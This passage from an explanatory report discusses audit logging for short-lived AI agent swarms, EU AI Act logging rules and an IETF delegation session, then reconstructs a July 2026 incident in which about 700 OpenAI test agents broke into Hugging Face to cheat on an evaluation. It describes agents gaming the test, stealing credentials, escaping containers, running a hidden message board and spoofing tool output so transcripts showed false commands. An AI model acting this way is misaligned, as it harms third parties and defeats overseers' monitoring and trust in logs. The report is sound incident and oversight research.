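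| Sequence number | 41 | Reveals missing records. |

The orchestrator records an agent's parent when the agent starts, and nothing changes that record later, so it remains clear who the parent was even if the parent exits early, as C did.

The orchestrator assigns sequence numbers before it sends anything, so a record that someone deletes later leaves a gap. If the last record is missing, there is no gap, so the orchestrator's own exit record should include the final number it used.

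In a similar example record from Kühlewind and Birkholz, agent-42 passes a sub-agent permission to send email, and the permission expires 29 minutes later. Their example has no model or sequence number, but adding the permission and its expiry to the table above would let an investigator see what the instance was allowed to do as well as who started it.

They also put the whole chain of delegation in each action record, from the user through every agent involved. A single surviving record is then enough to recover the full lineage, whereas a Sysmon event goes back only as far as the parent. The agent can also present the same chain to a database in its access token. If the database logs the chain with each query, the investigator can tell which of the 300 instances made the query.

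Claude Code's hooks allow a partial version of this design. A hook that runs before each tool call can block the call, including one that launches a sub-agent, whereas the start hook cannot prevent a sub-agent from starting. The pre-call hook could send a creation record and wait for the receipt. If no receipt arrived, it would have to deny the launch explicitly, because Claude Code continues with its usual permission checks when a hook exits normally without a decision.

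The design covers only instances that the orchestrator starts. A sub-agent with shell access could use credentials it found in a file to launch a separate agent. Kernel-level recording might capture the new process, but the instance would have no creation record.

### When no exit record arrives

The exit record contains the instance's ID, the time and the reason for ending, such as completion, an error or cancellation. It can also include the number of tool calls, so an investigator can check whether any are missing.

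If the orchestrator crashes, it sends no exit records, and its instances would appear to run forever. The log service should close their records after a timeout. Suppose agent-7f3a makes its last tool call at 14:02:21 and its credentials expire at 14:12:07. If no exit record has arrived by then, the log service adds one marked "presumed ended" and includes both times. The instance could have stopped at any point after its last call, and after 14:12:07 it could no longer use those credentials.

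Without the mark, anyone calculating lifetimes from the log would count agent-7f3a as having lived for ten minutes, when it may have lived for 14 seconds. If a real exit record arrives late, the log service should keep both records, since overwriting the first would hide the delay.

A fixed timeout would be wrong for long sessions, some of which stay open for more than 200 hours. Short-lived credentials solve this problem because an instance that is still working has to renew them, and each renewal is evidence that it is still running. For a tighter estimate, each instance could send a signal every five seconds, but 300 instances would produce 60 records a second with almost no information in them.

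The design can also produce records of instances that never ran. If the orchestrator crashes after storing the record but before starting the instance, the log contains only a creation record for that instance. For an investigator, this is a smaller problem than an instance that ran without a record. Adding a second record after each successful start would distinguish instances that started from those that never did.

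### Delay and dependence on the log service

Waiting for a receipt takes perhaps 10 milliseconds if the log service is in the same data centre. That would seriously delay a command that lives for 50 milliseconds, but a single agent step takes a median of about five seconds, so the wait adds 0.2 percent to one step. If the orchestrator started 300 instances one after another, the waits would add three seconds in total, but it can send all 300 records in one request and wait once.

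Dependence on the log service is the bigger drawback. A service that is available 99.9 percent of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year, and no new instance can start then. Anyone who can overload the service can also stop the company's agents, which is the same risk as with the halt setting in Linux audit.

As a compromise, the orchestrator can write the record to its own disk when the log service is down and forward it later. The record then survives a program crash, but an intruder who controls the machine can delete it. That risk may be acceptable for agents that summarise documents. For agents that can move money, it seems better to refuse to start new instances without a receipt, though instances already running can continue through a short outage.

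### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, which does not yet apply, requires that high-risk AI systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over the system's lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes, monitoring the system after its release, and monitoring its operation. Other articles require companies to keep the logs for at least six months, which would have been long enough to cover the 84-day delay in the Australian case.

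The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the part of the AI Act that contains Article 12. That part now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives 2 August 2026 as the original date for the first group and lists automatic logging among the postponed duties. Most systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly.

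The "lifetime" in Article 12 is that of the whole system, which may run for years and start millions of agent instances. The article does not mention instances. It requires logs to record the start and end time of each use only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. For other systems, the logs must provide traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. A regulator could argue that a swarm screening job applications is not traceable unless its log shows which instance rejected each applicant, but the text leaves that open. A swarm that writes ordinary software would usually fall outside the rule.

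### The IETF session on delegation

Common formats would let an investigator follow a task from one company's agents to another's. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, discussed this at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November 2026. The session was a "birds of a feather" meeting, where participants consider whether to start new work in an area.

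In May, Kühlewind (2026) requested an IETF session in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, arguing that existing logs, traces and authorisation systems each capture part of what happens but lack a shared way to connect a user's intent, the chain of delegation and the resulting actions. The IETF declined the request in July. The agenda for the IETF session in November allotted 90 minutes, including 30 for open discussion of the scope and charter of a possible working group, and excluded presentations of specific solutions.

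Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture, which they updated in September, is an individual draft with no formal standing as a standard. It mentions agents that are "very short-lived", such as those that handle a delegated sub-task, and proposes a log service separate from the agents it records. Services that agents use, such as the customer database, would keep their own records, so an investigator could compare the two. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this comparison fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude. They also leave real-time enforcement out of scope, so the draft does not require a record to be stored before an agent receives credentials.

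Existing standards are often unclear about what an ID refers to. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that another session at the meeting discussed this problem in OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access. Its client IDs have not always distinguished a piece of software from one running instance of it. If all 300 sub-agents present the software's ID, a reader can't tell them apart even in a complete log.

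Better IDs also make it easier to track the people who use agents. In Flanagan's example, someone asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline needs only the booking, but a record that links the user's request to every later action could also reveal the medical condition and the interview. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain of delegation with an opaque code when a request leaves the company. An investigator at the airline would then need the company's help to find out which agent instance made the booking.

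## Three records of one agent swarm: the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. About 700 of the agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for something that would help them cheat on the test. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a small outside team later reconstructed what happened, each from different records.

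### Where the records came from

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes thousands of actions "across a swarm of short-lived sandboxes" (isolated environments for running code). It also says that AI tools had analysed "the full attacker action log" of more than 17,000 events.

That log came largely from outside Hugging Face. According to a later timeline, summarized in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents had taken over a sandbox belonging to a customer of another company. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved "some of the agent logs" from that sandbox and matched them with its own platform logs, so calling the log "full" overstated it.

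The final count in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* is 17,613 actions, in about 6,280 clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day:

| Day | Recovered actions |
| --- | --- |
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 |

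According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems early on Saturday. They had already taken 4,914 actions, 28 percent of the total, on Thursday and Friday. Of these, Hugging Face's logs could have included only the ones that reached its public services.

The outside team was two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, working under contract to METR. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, used about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI, each containing one agent's reasoning and actions. They also had 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had improvised in OpenAI's package store, a shared service for installing software. About 1,200 agents used the board, although OpenAI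 had intended to keep them isolated from one another.

| | Hugging Face | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main records | Agent logs from the other company's sandbox, plus platform logs | Transcripts and message board | Transcripts, service logs and security alerts |
| Main gaps | An unknown share of the agent logs | Times of individual actions, parts of transcripts | Credentials shared by many agents |
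| How it identifies agents | Describes the intruder as one agent | Matches messages to transcripts | Usually gives the model, not the individual agent |
| Time taken | Hours for the first analysis, two weeks to the published timeline | Six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August | 37 days from linking the two incidents to publishing its report |

### Missing and false records

In its disclosure, Hugging Face did not say whether any evidence was lost when the short-lived sandboxes were removed. The timeline's summary also gives no estimate of how many agent logs were missing. Dividing 17,613 actions among 700 agents gives about 25 each, which is very few for agents that often ran for days. Some agents joined only briefly, but the recovered log probably covers a small part of what the swarm did.

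Some of the agents' files outlasted the sandboxes. The security firm HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* draws on more than 500 items the agents left in public repositories. Hugging Face deciphered most but not all of the encrypted material it recovered, and Wijk and colleagues decoded 4,489 of the 5,855 files they identified on the message board.

At OpenAI, when an agent's container reset, the recent part of its transcript was lost, but any messages it had posted stayed on the board. Wijk and colleagues estimated the loss by picking 100 random messages and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's activity, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90 percent of it. Checking the transcripts against the board revealed these gaps,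 just as checking an event stream against a snapshot can reveal missing events.

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after agents had gained administrator access to the package store, so the agents could have edited or deleted messages during that week. Wijk and colleagues found no successful deletions but could not rule them out.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues worked these out themselves and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Their results are close to those in OpenAI's report:

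| Event | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent posts working Hugging Face credentials | about 09:40, 10 July | 09:41 |
| Agents first extract data from production systems | about 04:40, 11 July | 04:38 |
| An agent first runs a command on a production server | about 16:00, 11 July | 16:07 |

The agreement may not be fully independent, since the team relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details.

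More seriously, some transcripts contain false entries. Agents had found a way to make a tool call appear to run one command while it ran another. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the output was "SPOOFTEST" and came back immediately. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of such substitutions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent. All were small, obvious tests, but subtler substitutions would have been harder to detect.

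OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". That seems to contradict the 96 transcripts, but both could be accurate if the tool's output was already false when it was logged and nobody altered the transcripts afterwards. A kernel-level record of process starts might have revealed the real command. But the agents had broken out of their containers to make the substitution, so they might also have been able to reach a recorder on the same machine.

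### Which agent did what

Hugging Face's timeline, as excerpted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describes the intruder as "an autonomous AI agent". The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts the later figure of 700 with an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible. The agents used the same compromised sandbox as a base, which would have made them hard for Hugging Face to tell apart.

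Until early July, many workloads used the same credential for OpenAI's package store, much as the 300 instances in the earlier example shared one database account.

Agents posted on the message board under names they had made up. Wijk and colleagues were initially unsure whether each name belonged to one agent. On 13 July, one agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. At least 19 agents published keys for digital signatures, but they signed only 429 messages in the period under investigation.

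The researchers solved most of the problem with a larger set of transcripts. OpenAI had first given them about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their third visit, the company gave them 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the board. They could then trace almost any message to the transcript of the agent that wrote it, whatever name the agent had used.

They could also trace who had asked an agent to do something. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work from a single coordinator, either directly or through other agents. A creation record would not have shown this link, because OpenAI's test software, not the coordinator, had started the agents. To find out why an agent changed what it was doing, an investigator needed to know which messages it had read as well as what had started it.

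### What only the developer's records could answer

Within days, Hugging Face could work out from its records what the intruder had reached and which credentials to replace, but it still didn't know which model was involved or who was running it.

The two companies found the answer by combining their evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in an outside account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had also come across that storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package store.

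Transcripts were the best evidence of what the agents intended. OpenAI's report dates the first message on the rebuilt package store's board to 16:01 on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues date the main board's first message to about 23:00. Agents wrote messages by creating folders with the text as the folder name. Seven hours before it posted a message, the agent that started the main board had discovered that it could create folders, and it made several as tests. The 16:01 entry is probably one of those tests. A reader can tell a test from a message by the agent's reasoning, but not from a log of new folders.

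Even with the transcripts, the agents' motives were open to interpretation. Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to classify the main motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The tools classified about 60 percent as trying to learn how the test was scored, and roughly 30 percent as trying to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The researchers had not checked these classifications carefully and thought the two motives often overlapped. OpenAI, which also had the transcripts, still describes the intrusion as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

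The transcripts also don't show why a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at once at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them. An exit record that included a reason might have settled the question.

### Whether a list of running agents would have helped

Many of these agents ran long enough for a periodic inventory to record them. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, so an hourly list of OpenAI's running agents would have included all 533.

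The list would have done little to reveal the attack, though. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents for the tests, so the 700 attackers were at most 7 percent of them. Each would have appeared as part of an approved test, indistinguishable from agents that were doing what OpenAI had asked.

According to the excerpts from skybrian, each of the "short-lived sandboxes" in Hugging Face's disclosure started from scratch, but the intruder rebuilt its tools and continued. An hourly list of sandboxes could have missed most of them, even if an hourly list of agents included nearly every attacker.

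A current list of running models would have been more useful for shutting the agents down. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using the main model's family were off, but OpenAI then found another version with little traffic and shut it down on 29 July. A complete list might have revealed it six days earlier. OpenAI is now building tools to find and stop tests by workload, agent type or task.

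### Warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI had evidence of the agents' behaviour weeks before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to the test and found that agents were using the package store as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports.

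Another alert followed on 5 July, after heavy agent activity made the package store unavailable. This time, responders found that someone had gained administrator access. They took the store offline, and OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet recognised that the message board existed or that the agents' communication was significant.

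The June responders had therefore identified the important behaviour, but the company did not act on it strongly enough. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

In July, nobody was checking the most revealing records, which were the agents' own reasoning. The agents wrote openly there about cheating and using stolen credentials, but OpenAI's monitoring of model reasoning had focused on internal coding work, not research tests like this one. The attack began on 11 July, and the next alert OpenAI describes came on 19 July. OpenAI took another day to connect its agents with the intrusion.

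OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate is made in hindsight, but the timing is plausible because one agent was asking others for Hugging Face credentials on the morning of 9 July, almost two days before agents extracted the first production data.

The transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), too much for people to read in full in time. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of AI processing to analyse them and still had to correct mistakes, including a draft chart that left out a large amount of data.

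Commercial models refused to analyse the logs because they contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. Wijk and colleagues ran into similar safety filters until OpenAI gave them access without them.

Hugging Face's alerts may also have been slow to reach people. About two-thirds of the recovered actions happened over the weekend, and the company has since changed its system so that a serious signal reaches a responder "in minutes, any day of the week".
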